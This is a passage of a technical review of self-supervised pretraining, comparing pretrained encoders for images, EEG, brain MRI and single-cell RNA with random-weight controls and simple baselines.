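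Masked autoencoders still do very well after fine-tuning. Balestriero and LeCun cite a rise in ImageNet accuracy from about 70 to 84 per cent. Real encoders also store many numbers, so they can keep the details needed to assign a label along with the background. In the Web-DINO study, a masked autoencoder even did better at reading text than the view-matching encoder of the same size. The variance argument is therefore better at explaining why such encoders need long training and fine-tuning than at showing that their features are uninformative. The need for fine-tuning may still be a serious problem for someone with few labels, because the 84 per cent comes from fine-tuning on all of ImageNet's labels.

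### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts the representation of a missing part or another view. In I-JEPA, the version for images, one encoder processes the visible part of a photograph, and a second network uses its output to predict the representations of hidden patches. These target representations can omit details such as the position of every blade of grass, so the encoder no longer has to record them. But the targets can also omit all information about the image, which is the collapse described earlier. I-JEPA prevents this in much the same way as DINO, by computing the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

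In November 2025, Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, proposed replacing such devices with a single requirement. Over the whole dataset, the representations should form a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder puts every image at one point, so it fails immediately. The loss is

ℓ = (1 − λ) × (disagreement between views) + λ × (departure from the bell curve).

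The program calculates the disagreement by making large and small crops of a photograph and measuring how far each crop's representation is from the average representation of the large crops. For the second part, it projects the representations onto about a thousand random directions and compares the distribution of values along each direction with a standard bell curve. The recommended λ is 0.05. In this form, LeJEPA is closer to view matching than to filling in hidden patches.

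The cats and dogs example illustrates the argument for equal spread. Suppose the encoder stores both the background and the mark, with variances of 9 and 1. Probes usually include a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the weight on a feature with variance *v* to *v*/(*v* + *p*) of its ideal value, where *p* is the strength of the penalty. With *p* = 1, the probe uses 90 per cent of the ideal weight for the background but only 50 per cent for the mark. If both had a variance of 5, it would use 83 per cent for each, which is much better for recognising animals and slightly worse for judging brightness. Balestriero and LeCun prove that equal spread is the safest choice when the later task is unknown. A developer who knew the task could do better by favouring the relevant features.

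LeJEPA's highest reported linear-probe score after pretraining on ImageNet is 79 per cent, slightly below the 79.8 per cent that SimCLR v2 reached in 2020, so its main attraction is simplicity and stability. The method worked without retuning on about 50 architectures, and all of them scored between 91.5 and 95 per cent on a set of ten ImageNet categories.

The table shows how well frozen encoders did with few labels, averaged over eight datasets including cars, flowers and textures. STOP is a later improvement to I-JEPA.

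| Encoder | Parameters | Passes through ImageNet | 1 label per category | 10 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, transformer | 304 million | 100 | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| LeJEPA, convolutional | 660 million | 100 | 31.6% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with STOP | 632 million | 300 | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

The improved I-JEPA leads LeJEPA in every column of the results table and the averages are close, although Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA. LeJEPA reached its averages with a third as many training passes, and one of its encoders was half the size.

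Its results on galaxy images are more promising. Balestriero and LeCun pretrained small encoders on just 11,000 of these images, then used the encoders to classify the galaxies into ten types. They beat DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had learned from vast numbers of ordinary photographs, whether there was one label per type or thousands in all. With one label per type, the lead over DINOv3 was small, at 31.1 per cent against 30.2.

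LeJEPA still depends on someone choosing views that share the content a later task needs. If both views of an animal contain the same background, the background is as predictable as the animal, and the loss does not favour the animal. The bell curve constrains how the representations spread out but does not determine what they represent.

### When a better pretext score helps

Unlike the loss on the puzzles, LeJEPA's training loss seems to indicate how good the encoder is. Across many settings, the rank correlation between low training loss and high accuracy was about 0.85. It rose to nearly 0.99 when Balestriero and LeCun divided the loss by a power of λ, which makes runs with different values of λ comparable. But they found the best power using labelled results, and they tested the relation only within their own method. If it held more widely, developers could tune pretraining without labels.

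More pretraining can also help, but the gains are limited. In *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025) pretrained a tiny transformer with 5 million parameters to fill in hidden patches. They then fine-tuned it to separate pets from their backgrounds and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining images | 250 labelled images | 2,000 | 6,000 |
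|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 56.9 | 65.1 |
| 45,000 | 52.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| 100,000 | 55.9 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| 200,000 | 57.1 | 64.7 | 68.8 |

With 250 labels, the best pretrained network slightly outscored an unpretrained one with 2,000, so the saving *U* was a little over 7. With 2,000 labels, *U* was just under 2. Doubling the pretraining images from 100,000 to 200,000 added at most 1.2 points in any column, which Bridge and colleagues attribute to the network's small size. The experiment shows that more pretraining helped, but because they did not compare reconstruction scores, it does not show that a lower pixel error identifies a better encoder.

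They also found that labels can damage a representation. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained some networks to classify about 14,000 labelled landscape photographs. This lowered the final score in every case, for example from 52.7 to 48.9 with the fewest pretraining images and labels. Their explanation is that classification needs only one answer for the whole image, so it does not train a small network to keep its patches distinct.

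The most direct test of pretext scores used machine sounds. Factories want to detect faulty machines by their noise but have few recordings of faults, so developers train encoders on normal sounds with a pretext task. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (Shin and Lee, 2026) compared such encoders on nine types of machine and measured how well each representation separated faulty from normal sounds, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

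The encoder with the best pretext score was often worse at detecting faults than one with a lower score. Among networks trained to isolate a machine's sound from a noisy mixture, the one with the best separation score reached 70.2 at fault detection, while one that separated sounds less well reached 74.2. Among encoders pretrained on general audio, the one best at recognising everyday sounds scored 58.9 at fault detection, compared with 77.6 for one whose recognition score was slightly lower. In SimSiam, a view-matching method without negatives, larger networks matched views more closely but detected faults less well, down to the level of guessing. Their representations had become more alike for all sounds, a sign of partial collapse.

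After correcting for the number of comparisons, Shin and Lee found no significant relation in any of 21 tests. However, each test used only five to nine encoders, which weakens this evidence. With five encoders, a perfect match or perfect reversal of the two rankings has a 1 in 60 probability of arising by chance, which is too high to survive the correction on its own. Several of the measured correlations were strongly positive. The reversals are more informative because they show that choosing the encoder with the best pretext score can lower performance by several points or more.

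A pretext task can also be useful even when scores on it don't reliably predict performance on the final task. In a comparison using one family of encoders, training networks to identify which individual machine made a sound gave the best results, but the networks' scores on that task did not reliably predict which would detect faults best. The task used machine identity numbers as labels, which a factory already has.

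## Brain recordings: EEG encoders that gain little from pretraining and MRI encoders that gain more

Hospitals and laboratories collect far more brain recordings and scans than specialists have time to label. Self-supervised learning can use what they leave unlabelled, but how much it helps depends on the kind of data. In an October 2026 evaluation, half of the EEG encoders did no better than the same networks with random weights at recognising sleep stages or emotions. In a 2025 brain MRI competition, most pretrained networks beat networks trained on labels alone, with as few as 21 labelled cases. Some of the contrast arises because researchers asked different questions in the two fields.

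### What EEG and MRI record

An EEG measures voltage hundreds of times a second through electrodes on the scalp. Much of the information is in rhythms. For example, slow waves of up to 4 cycles a second dominate deep sleep, and imagining a hand movement weakens rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles a second over part of the brain. Other information is in the timing. An *event-related potential* is a small voltage change at a fixed delay after an event. One example is the P300, which appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something they were waiting for. MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves to make a detailed three-dimensional picture of the brain's tissue.

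Labelling EEG or MRI data can take a lot of expert time. To label eight hours of sleep, a technician judges each 30-second stretch of the recording, 960 in all. To label a tumour, a doctor traces its outline through a stack of images. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a small fraction of hospital scans are ever labelled, typically for research. Privacy rules also keep collections small and separate. Some EEG labels take almost no work. In an experiment on imagined movement, the computer tells the volunteer what to imagine and stores the instruction with the recording, so volunteers are scarce rather than labels.

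### Six EEG encoders and three controls

Jeon and colleagues tested five public encoders and one of their own, which used LeJEPA's bell-curve requirement. The tasks included detecting Alzheimer's disease, abnormal recordings and the P300, and recognising imagined movements, sleep stages and emotions. They cut all recordings into five-second windows and trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder. They also added three controls that most papers introducing EEG encoders leave out.

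The first was the random-initialisation control. The second was a *band-power baseline*, which measures the signal's strength in five frequency bands at each electrode and gives the logarithms to the same linear classifier. For the third, Jeon and colleagues chose which layer of the encoder to probe using separate validation data, because scores differ between layers and the best test score is partly luck. On three of the benchmarks, this lowered the reported scores, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

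The table shows the results for sleep and emotion. The sleep scores are accuracies averaged over five stages, so guessing gives 20. The emotion scores also run from 0 to 100, and guessing among the eight emotions gives about 12.

| Encoder | Sleep: pretrained | Sleep: random weights | Emotion: pretrained | Emotion: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 59.6 | 46.1 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| LaBraM | 52.7 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
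| EEGPT | 55.2 | 58.4 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| LUNA | 56.8 | 59.3 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| LuMamba | 56.5 | 60.1 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Jeon and colleagues' own | 36.6 | 36.0 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Band power (no encoder) | 51.1–52.0 | | 17.7–19.0 | |

Random weights did better than pretrained ones for three of the six encoders on both tasks, and an untrained network had the highest sleep score. In a separate check, two random versions of the same encoder differed by 0.03 on average, so only the larger gaps, such as CBraMod's on sleep, are safe to interpret. Band power beat every pretrained encoder on emotion. On imagined movement, it reached 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 37 for the best encoder and 25 for guessing. Pretraining helped most consistently with the P300, where five of the six encoders improved.

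Pretraining seldom produced a clear gain, even when the models were fine-tuned. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned all six models on five benchmarks, five times each, and compared them with the same models started from random weights. They called a difference clear if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between runs. Of the 30 pairs of model and benchmark, five had a clear gain and one a clear loss. The largest gain was on imagined movement, where pretraining raised CBraMod's score by 0.237 to 0.848 (guessing would score 0.5). EEGNet, a small convolutional network trained only on the labels, scored 0.796 on the same task. The clear loss was on detecting Alzheimer's disease, where pretraining lowered LUNA's score by 0.290.

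Pretraining probably helps a little, but too little to detect reliably in any one pair. The average gain was positive in 23 of the 30 pairs, when about 15 would be expected if pretraining made no difference, and the average over all 30 was about 0.03.

To check whether pretraining helped more with fewer labels, Jeon and colleagues also cut the labels to a tenth on three benchmarks, which left about 35 labelled windows on the smallest. The difference between pretrained and random encoders moved in favour of pretraining by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 cases, and in three of those the pretrained encoder was still worse. So the lack of a clear advantage from pretraining was not due to plentiful labels, at least for frozen encoders on these tasks. The check did not include sleep.

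The shared protocol may have disadvantaged some models. CBraMod, for example, was pretrained on 30-second windows but tested on five-second ones. Choosing a learning rate for each model would have raised the fine-tuned scores by 0.031 on average. Jeon and colleagues also set their rule for choosing layers after the first results, so they call their study exploratory.

### Larger gains on sleep and clinical recordings

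A larger study the following month, *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026), compared 23 frozen pretrained encoders with copies that had random weights, and found a clearer pattern across 34 datasets. It measured performance by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Pretraining raised kappa by 0.162 on sleep tasks and 0.105 on clinical tasks, but by only 0.029 on imagined movement and not at all on event-related potentials.

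The last two tasks could be learned, since EEGNet scored 0.41 on imagined movement and 0.26 on event-related potentials, but the pretrained encoders scored 0.10 and 0.02. On sleep, pretraining raised the average from 0.27 to 0.43, closing most of the gap to EEGNet's 0.53.

The gain on sleep seems to conflict with the results of Jeon and colleagues, possibly because they could probe early layers, where a random network may still hold information that its later layers scramble. The studies' results also differ on event-related potentials. Jeon and colleagues tested the P300 on people whose recordings were also in the training data, while Maye-Lasserre and colleagues always tested on new people, which is harder.

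The average benefit of pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002 when Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave both classifiers traditional measurements, mainly the power at each frequency and the relations between electrodes. The encoders had mostly learned information that these measurements already provide.

Pretraining does not guarantee clinical gains either. On 1,187 Korean recordings from people with dementia, mild cognitive impairment or neither, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* reports scores of 0.527 to 0.677 for five pretrained encoders and 0.734 for simple features. In a separate comparison on the same collection, the encoder REVE scored 0.667 with random weights and 0.570 with pretrained ones. A linear probe on any of the five encoders also perfectly distinguished recordings in the Korean collection from those in a Western one. The encoders therefore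 clearly capture differences in equipment, preparation or population, even where they capture little about the disease.

### How random weights produce useful features

A single convolutional filter shows how a probe can find useful information in an untrained network. The filter slides along a recording and computes a weighted sum of nearby values. Even with random weights, it responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. The average of its squared output is

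*y* = Σ *g*(*f*) × *P*(*f*),

where the sum runs over frequencies *f*, *P*(*f*) is the power of the recording at that frequency, and *g*(*f*) is how strongly the filter passes it. Every random filter therefore measures some mixture of the powers.

Suppose a recording has only slow waves with power *S* and fast waves with power *F*, and two random filters give

*y*₁ = 0.9*S* + 0.2*F* and *y*₂ = 0.3*S* + 0.8*F*.

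Neither filter measures the fast waves alone, but 0.9*y*₂ − 0.3*y*₁ equals 0.66*F*. If *S* is 10 and *F* is 2, the filters give 9.4 and 4.6, and the combination gives 1.32, which is 0.66 × 2. A linear classifier can learn such a combination from labels. With hundreds of filters, it can approximate the power in almost any band, even though the filters are untrained. Real encoders don't simply square their outputs, but they also mix the signal and pass it through nonlinear steps.

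An encoder's architecture can affect its scores more than pretraining does. In the encoder built by Jeon and colleagues, a programming error made the first layer block nearly all frequencies above one cycle a second. The frozen encoder ranked first of the six on imagined movement and the P300, where slow changes in voltage can help, and last on Alzheimer's disease, sleep and emotion, which depend more on faster rhythms. On one test of imagined movement, it scored 0.708 with pretrained weights and 0.702 with random ones.

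ROCKET, a method published in 2020, deliberately uses random filters and never trains them. It applies 10,000 of these filters to a time series and records each filter's highest output and how often its output is positive. It then trains a linear classifier on the resulting 20,000 numbers.

### The same test on other time series

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) checked whether the pattern extends beyond EEG in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested seven pretrained models on a public archive of 30 classification tasks, including handwriting, heartbeats, spoken digits and the movements of worms. They froze each model, made five randomly initialized copies of it, and trained four kinds of classifier on the outputs. After leaving out combinations they could not complete, they had 183 comparisons.

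Pretraining improved results in 127 comparisons, worsened them in 53 and made no difference in three. All seven models improved on average, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, with a mean gain of 2.58 points. Only NuTime's gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Larger models did not gain more. The three sizes of MOMENT improved by 2.3, 1.4 and 1.8 points, from smallest to largest.

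The effect of pretraining varies so much between tasks that these averages are little help to a developer with one particular task. Pretraining raised the smallest MOMENT model's accuracy on worm movements from 52.5 to 74.0 per cent. On recordings of the brain's magnetic field during hand movements, it lowered the model's accuracy from 48.8 to 27.0 per cent.

On the 24 tasks that every method completed, ROCKET averaged 75.4 per cent, and the best pretrained model, Mantis, averaged 73.1. Two other methods without pretraining, Hydra and Quant, both averaged 75.2. The comparison slightly favours ROCKET, because each pretrained model's score is averaged over four classifiers, including any that suited it badly. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested only frozen models, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning would increase the benefit of pretraining.

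### What the EEG pretext task leaves out

Random features explain why untrained encoders do well but not why pretraining adds so little on some tasks. Most EEG encoders learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording, and Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested whether doing this requires the information needed to recognize imagined movements and event-related potentials.

Any recording can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a starting point. For each frequency, researchers shifted the starting points by a random amount that was the same at every electrode. This keeps the strength of every rhythm and the relations between electrodes, but destroys the shape of the signal and the timing of events. They then pretrained one encoder on real recordings and another on the scrambled ones, and tested both on real recordings.

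The two encoders did equally well, with average scores of 0.347 and 0.349 over six tasks, compared with 0.146 for random weights. The encoder pretrained on scrambled recordings filled in gaps in real ones almost as accurately as the other encoder. But when EEGNet was trained on scrambled recordings, its score on event-related potentials fell from 0.341 to zero, and its scores on two tests of imagined movement fell from 0.440 to 0.168 and from 0.395 to 0.075. Its scores on sleep and abnormal recordings barely changed. Pretraining therefore worked with only the recordings' rhythms, which are enough for sleep but not for tasks that depend on when something happens.

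A second experiment ruled out two other explanations, that the encoder could not represent this information or had pretrained on the wrong kind of recording. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pretrained an encoder on recordings from the tasks themselves, with and without an additional loss for predicting the labels:

| Training | Imagined movement | Event-related potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in gaps only | 0.074 | 0.005 |
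| Filling in gaps and predicting labels | 0.367 | 0.277 |
| Then continuing with both | 0.291 | 0.260 |
| Then continuing without labels | 0.146 | 0.013 |

The same network could learn both to fill in gaps in the recordings and to predict their labels, and its gap-filling error rose by less than 1 per cent. When the labels were removed, it lost most of what it had learned from them. Giving it 7.5 times as many unlabelled recordings of event-related potentials did not help. This matches Balestriero and LeCun's argument about reconstructing images.

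The experiments covered encoders with up to 69 million parameters and 23,000 hours of recordings, so much larger models could behave differently. The tests with scrambled signals also included matching views and predicting representations, which gave similar results, but the experiment with labels used only reconstruction.

### FOMO25: brain scans with 21 to 200 labels

The FOMO25 challenge tested pretrained MRI encoders under the conditions they are meant for, with few labels and scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The organisers released 60,529 unlabelled scans from 11,187 people. In one track, teams could pretrain only on these scans, and in the other they could use any data. The teams then fine-tuned their models for three tasks: detecting an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel), outlining a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), and estimating a person's age.

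The labelled cases for the first two tasks came from India and those for the third from Boston, while all the test scans came from Denmark. For comparison, Munk and colleagues, who organised the challenge, trained two sets of networks on labels alone, one using the same cases as the teams and the other using Danish cases. The table compares them with the best model in the track restricted to the released scans.

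| Task and measure | Teams' labelled cases | Best pretrained | Labels only, same cases | Labels only, Danish cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 21 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.68 (80 cases) |
| Meningioma (overlap, from 0 to 1) | 23 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.24 (25 cases) |
| Age (average error in years) | 200 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 (200 cases) |

With 21 cases from India, the best pretrained model detected infarcts better than a network trained on 80 cases from Denmark. This is a substantial saving of labels, despite the change of country.

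The table somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because it shows a different winning model for each task, picked from ten after the test. Across all tasks, 16 of the 19 models ranked above the networks trained on the same cases, which is stronger evidence of a general benefit. Only two ranked above the networks trained on Danish cases, and the difference was statistically significant for one. Teams could also submit models to a Danish validation set as often as they liked, which gave them some indirect help from Danish labels.

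The absolute scores were too low for clinical use. An overlap of 0.26 means most outlines were badly wrong, and an age error of 11 years is large. In the track that allowed any data, one team reduced the age error to 6.8 years, which Munk and colleagues cite as an example of how well supervised learning works with large labelled datasets.

The challenge also had no random-initialisation control. Teams chose their own networks and fine-tuning methods, so better engineering may account for part of their lead over the organisers' networks. *BrainDINO* (2026), which reports on an encoder pretrained on 6.6 million MRI slices, lacks the same control. The frozen encoder matched or beat other pretrained encoders on tasks from outlining tumours to predicting survival, and its lead was largest when labels were scarce.

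### When the unlabelled collection is small too

FOMO25 supplied tens of thousands of scans for pretraining. A hospital without access to such a collection would have to pretrain on its own images. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* (Espis, Marzi and Diciotti, 2025) tested that situation on four tasks. Three had training sets of roughly a thousand images: distinguishing children and adolescents from adults and detecting Alzheimer's disease, both on brain MRI, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The fourth, detecting a retinal disease, had about 33,000.

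They pretrained on the images of each task, mostly with the view-matching method VICReg, and trained the classifiers on all, a tenth or a twentieth of the labels. They also varied how common the disease was in the training set, from 10 to 90 per cent. Supervised training usually did better, even with a twentieth of the labels, which was about 40 images for the smaller tasks. The exception was the retinal task with 1 per cent of the labels, about 335 images, where both VICReg and a masked autoencoder did considerably better. When one class was rare, self-supervised encoders generally lost more accuracy than supervised ones.

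This fits the idea that pretraining helps only when there are both many unlabelled images and few labels. However, Espis and colleagues froze the self-supervised encoders and trained only a linear layer on their outputs, whereas the supervised encoders learned from the labels throughout training. Fine-tuning the self-supervised encoders might have reduced the gap. They also used settings from earlier papers without tuning them, and call their results a conservative estimate of what self-supervised learning can do.

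### Why MRI encoders might gain more

The most obvious explanation, though only a partial one, is that the MRI and EEG studies used different comparisons. FOMO25 compared pretrained networks with supervised ones, while most of the EEG results compare frozen encoders with random copies or simple formulas. If FOMO25 had included random copies of the winning networks, their lead might have been smaller. The explanation is only partial because Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoders and found few clear gains.

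A second possibility is that EEG has better simple alternatives to pretraining. Frequency analysis reduces a recording to a few numbers that are useful for many tasks, but no comparably simple formula can outline a tumour on an MRI scan. The EEG half of this explanation has good support, since adding traditional measurements removed nearly all the benefit of pretraining. Nobody tested the MRI half in FOMO25. A fair test, at least for predicting age, would include a simple baseline such as the volumes of brain regions, which change with age.

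Experiments with scrambled signals and labels have made the mismatch between pretext and downstream tasks the best-tested explanation for the small gains on imagined movement and event-related potentials. In MRI, filling in missing tissue may require more of what the later tasks need, because both depend on anatomy. In FOMO25, models that learned by reconstruction tended to do better at outlining tumours, and those that combined it with view matching tended to do better at detecting infarcts. This only hints that the match between tasks matters, because FOMO25 had one outlining task and one detection task, and the teams differed in many other ways.

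The quantity of unlabelled data may explain why pretraining failed on a thousand medical images and worked on 60,000 scans, but those studies also differed in their tasks, networks and fine-tuning. It does not explain the EEG results, since REVE was pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. Within FOMO25, longer pretraining brought no meaningful improvement, and larger models had at most a slight advantage.

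The change of hospital could also matter, because pretraining on scans from many scanners may help an encoder handle differences that do not appear in the 21 labelled cases from India. To test this, researchers would have to fine-tune the same pretrained and randomly initialized networks on equal numbers of Indian and Danish cases, and see whether pretraining helps more when the test scans come from elsewhere.

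## Cells and DNA: pretrained models against simple methods

Self-supervised learning has had mixed results on cells and DNA, even though the field seems well suited to it. Biologists have measured gene activity in hundreds of millions of single cells and read the genomes of many species, but finding out what a cell is doing, or what a stretch of DNA is for, still takes experts and experiments. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that simple formulas could match or beat large pretrained models of cells on several tasks, and that two small DNA networks gained almost nothing from pretraining. A larger DNA network gained a great deal, and protein language models have been more successful than models of cells.

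### What single-cell models predict

A muscle cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes but use different ones. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts these copies for tens of thousands of genes in each cell. Biologists use the counts to try to work out a cell's type, whether a virus has infected it, or how it would respond if they switched a gene off.

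The counts are noisy because the method misses most of the RNA. Suppose a cell holds 10 RNA copies from one gene and the method has a 10 per cent chance of catching each copy. The average count is then 1, but 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰) it is zero, even though the gene is active. ElSheikh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-JEPA*, put the rate of these false zeros, called *dropouts*, at over 90 per cent.

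Most single-cell models learn by filling in hidden values, as BERT does with words. For example, scGPT predicts the activity of some genes from the activity of others, and Geneformer ranks a cell's genes by activity and predicts which gene belongs in a hidden position. TranscriptFormer learns to generate whole activity profiles, and its largest version was trained on 112 million cells from twelve species. Some developers hope to build "virtual cells" that biologists could use to simulate experiments.

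### A classifier built from ranks and averages

Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, compared such models with scTOP, a method that involves no neural network and no pretraining:

1. The program divides each gene's count by the cell's total and takes a logarithm. It then ranks the genes within the cell and converts each rank to a position on a bell curve. A gene in the middle of the ranking gets 0, and one at the 84th percentile gets 1.
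2. For each cell type, it averages the labelled training cells and converts the average in the same way. This gives one reference profile per type.
3. It writes a new cell's profile, as closely as possible, as a weighted sum of the reference profiles.
4. It assigns the cell to the type with the largest weight.

Ranking genes within each cell removes many differences between experiments, such as how much RNA each one captured. Averaging removes much of the noise from dropouts.

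The third step corrects for similarity between cell types. The weights are *A*⁻¹*b*, where *b* lists the overlaps between the new cell and each reference profile, and the matrix *A* holds the overlaps between the reference profiles. Suppose two reference profiles have length 1 and overlap by 0.8, and the new cell is 0.9 times the first profile. Its overlaps are 0.9 with the first and 0.72 with the second, so it looks fairly similar to both. The weights are 0.9 and 0, because the first profile accounts for both overlaps.

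Souza and Mehta first tried this on testis cells from eight mammals, from humans to platypuses. They built the classifier from labelled cells of one species and used it to identify cell types in the others. They scored the results with *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cells and false matches, and counts rare cell types as much as common ones. scTOP averaged 0.679. Of the linear classifiers built on the frozen outputs of pretrained models, the best used Geneformer and scored 0.639, while the one using TranscriptFormer scored 0.515.

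scTOP did have some help. It needs a catalogue of which genes correspond between species, although this also meant discarding many genes that have no known counterpart. It also used a different classifier from the pretrained models, so the representations may not explain the whole gap. The TranscriptFormer version in this test was TF-Sapiens, not the largest one with its twelve species, which might have coped better with unfamiliar animals.

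### Human tissues, where the pretrained model leads

The second test used cells from 26 human tissues, some with dozens of closely related cell types. scTOP alone did worse than the pretrained models because its single average profile per cell type loses too much detail. Souza and Mehta therefore kept scTOP's ranking step, then selected 22,000 informative genes in each tissue, reduced these to 220 numbers per cell with principal component analysis, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

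This longer pipeline scored 0.887, against 0.911 for TranscriptFormer. In Souza and Mehta's supplementary results, TranscriptFormer scored higher on 294 of 330 combinations of tissue and cell type, usually by a small margin, and the simple pipeline scored higher on 31. Souza and Mehta nevertheless attribute most of the remaining gap to a few difficult cell types.

The simple pipeline also used labels to choose its genes, keeping those with the highest ratio of variation between cell types to variation within them. This requires knowing the type of every training cell, whereas TranscriptFormer computes its representation without labels. A laboratory with five labelled cells per type could still use TranscriptFormer's representation but could not estimate those ratios reliably. Both classifiers trained on about 80 per cent of the labelled cells, so the experiment shows that pretraining adds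 little when labels are plentiful, but not how many labels it would save when they are scarce.

The simple approach also did well at recognising lung and immune cells infected with the virus that causes COVID-19. Souza and Mehta grouped similar cells into about 13 clusters and trained a separate linear classifier for each, because infection changes different cells in different ways. Their score of 0.850 was close to TranscriptFormer's and above most other pretrained models'. They estimate that preparing a cell this way takes at least 100,000 times less computation than running TranscriptFormer.

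They suggest that linear methods work because the data are nearly linear. To check, they compared the straight-line distance between two cells with the distance along a chain of similar cells. These distances can differ greatly when the data are curved, like points on a rolled-up sheet of paper. The correlation between the two distances was above 0.9 for human testis cells but 0.55 for cells from the ear. Large differences between unrelated cells probably dominate these correlations, so the fine distinctions between related types could still be less linear. That would fit TranscriptFormer's small lead on human tissues.

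### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Naming a cell's type is a fairly easy test for a model meant to act as a virtual cell. A harder test is to predict the results of a *perturbation* experiment, in which biologists raise or lower the activity of chosen genes and measure the activity of all the others. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five pretrained models and two other deep-learning models on this task.

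One dataset recorded the effects of changing 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The deep-learning models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other pairs. The simple method added up the effects of the single changes and used no data on pairs. If some other gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after changing gene A and 7 after changing gene B, this method predicts 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 after changing both. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than the simple method.

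Two changes can *interact*, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. None of the models found interactions better than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells, even though a learned model ought to help here because adding the separate effects cannot detect them.

For single genes that were absent from the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model,

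*Y* ≈ *b* + *GWP*ᵀ.

Here *Y* holds the activity of every measured gene after every perturbation, and *b* is each gene's average. *G* describes each measured gene by ten numbers, *P* does the same for each perturbation, and training fits the matrix *W* that connects them. No deep-learning model consistently beat this model, or even the average *b* alone.

The linear model could also test different kinds of pretraining, with *G* or *P* filled in from another source. Gene descriptions from models pretrained on cell atlases worked only slightly better than random numbers. With descriptions from perturbation experiments on another type of cell, the linear model outperformed everything else in the comparison. An atlas records which genes are active together, but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Perturbation data include this information but require an experiment for each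 gene.

All four datasets came from cancer cells, but other studies report similar results. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as established deep-learning methods on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled, because pretrained models do better on the measures used in some newer comparisons.

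The choice of measure can change how well a model appears to perform. Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, found that predicted and actual gene activity after a perturbation correlated at about 0.98 or 0.99 for every model they tried. Most genes hardly change, so a model can score this well by predicting almost no effect. When they looked only at the changes in the most affected genes, the best correlation was about 0.74 on two datasets and 0.46 on the largest. On one of the first two, GenePT did best. It represents each gene by a language model's encoding of a written description, so its information about genes came from what biologists had written about them.

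### When another model or objective helps

Chen, Zahedi and colleagues also compared six pretrained models on several other tasks, and none was best on all of them. When a program grouped cells by their representations from a version of scGPT, the groups matched expert labels well for the main cell types in the wall of the aorta, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For closely related immune cells, the score was 0.47. Two more passes of pretraining on those immune cells, without labels, raised this to 0.68, but the same treatment lowered another model, Nicheformer, from 0.21 to 0.14. One pretrained model may therefore succeed where another fails, and finding out which one suits a task still requires labels.

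ElSheikh and colleagues argue that reconstructing counts trains a model to represent measurement noise as well as biology, much as reconstructing pixels favours backgrounds. Their model, Cell-JEPA, keeps scGPT's reconstruction task and adds one like I-JEPA's, in which the model sees a cell with some values hidden and predicts the representation of the complete cell. Because many genes carry information about a cell's type, this representation should depend less on any single unreliable count.

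ElSheikh and colleagues pretrained both versions on the same 800,000 kidney cells and tested them on blood cells without fine-tuning. The new objective raised the clustering score from 0.53 to 0.72. It also improved predictions of a cell's overall state after a perturbation. But predictions of the change itself got worse, with the correlation falling from 0.10 to 0.06 on one dataset and from 0.17 to 0.12 on another. They suggest that an encoder trained to give stable descriptions may ignore the small differences a perturbation makes. They compared Cell-JEPA only with scGPT, so we don't know whether it would beat ranks and averages.

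### DNA models with and without pretraining

DNA sequencing is much more exact than counting RNA, and a DNA model can train on the sequence itself by predicting hidden letters or the ones that come next. Satter, Islam and Islam (2026) point out in *Pruning DNA Sequence* that labels for what a stretch of DNA does depend on laboratory tests, which are far slower and more expensive than sequencing.

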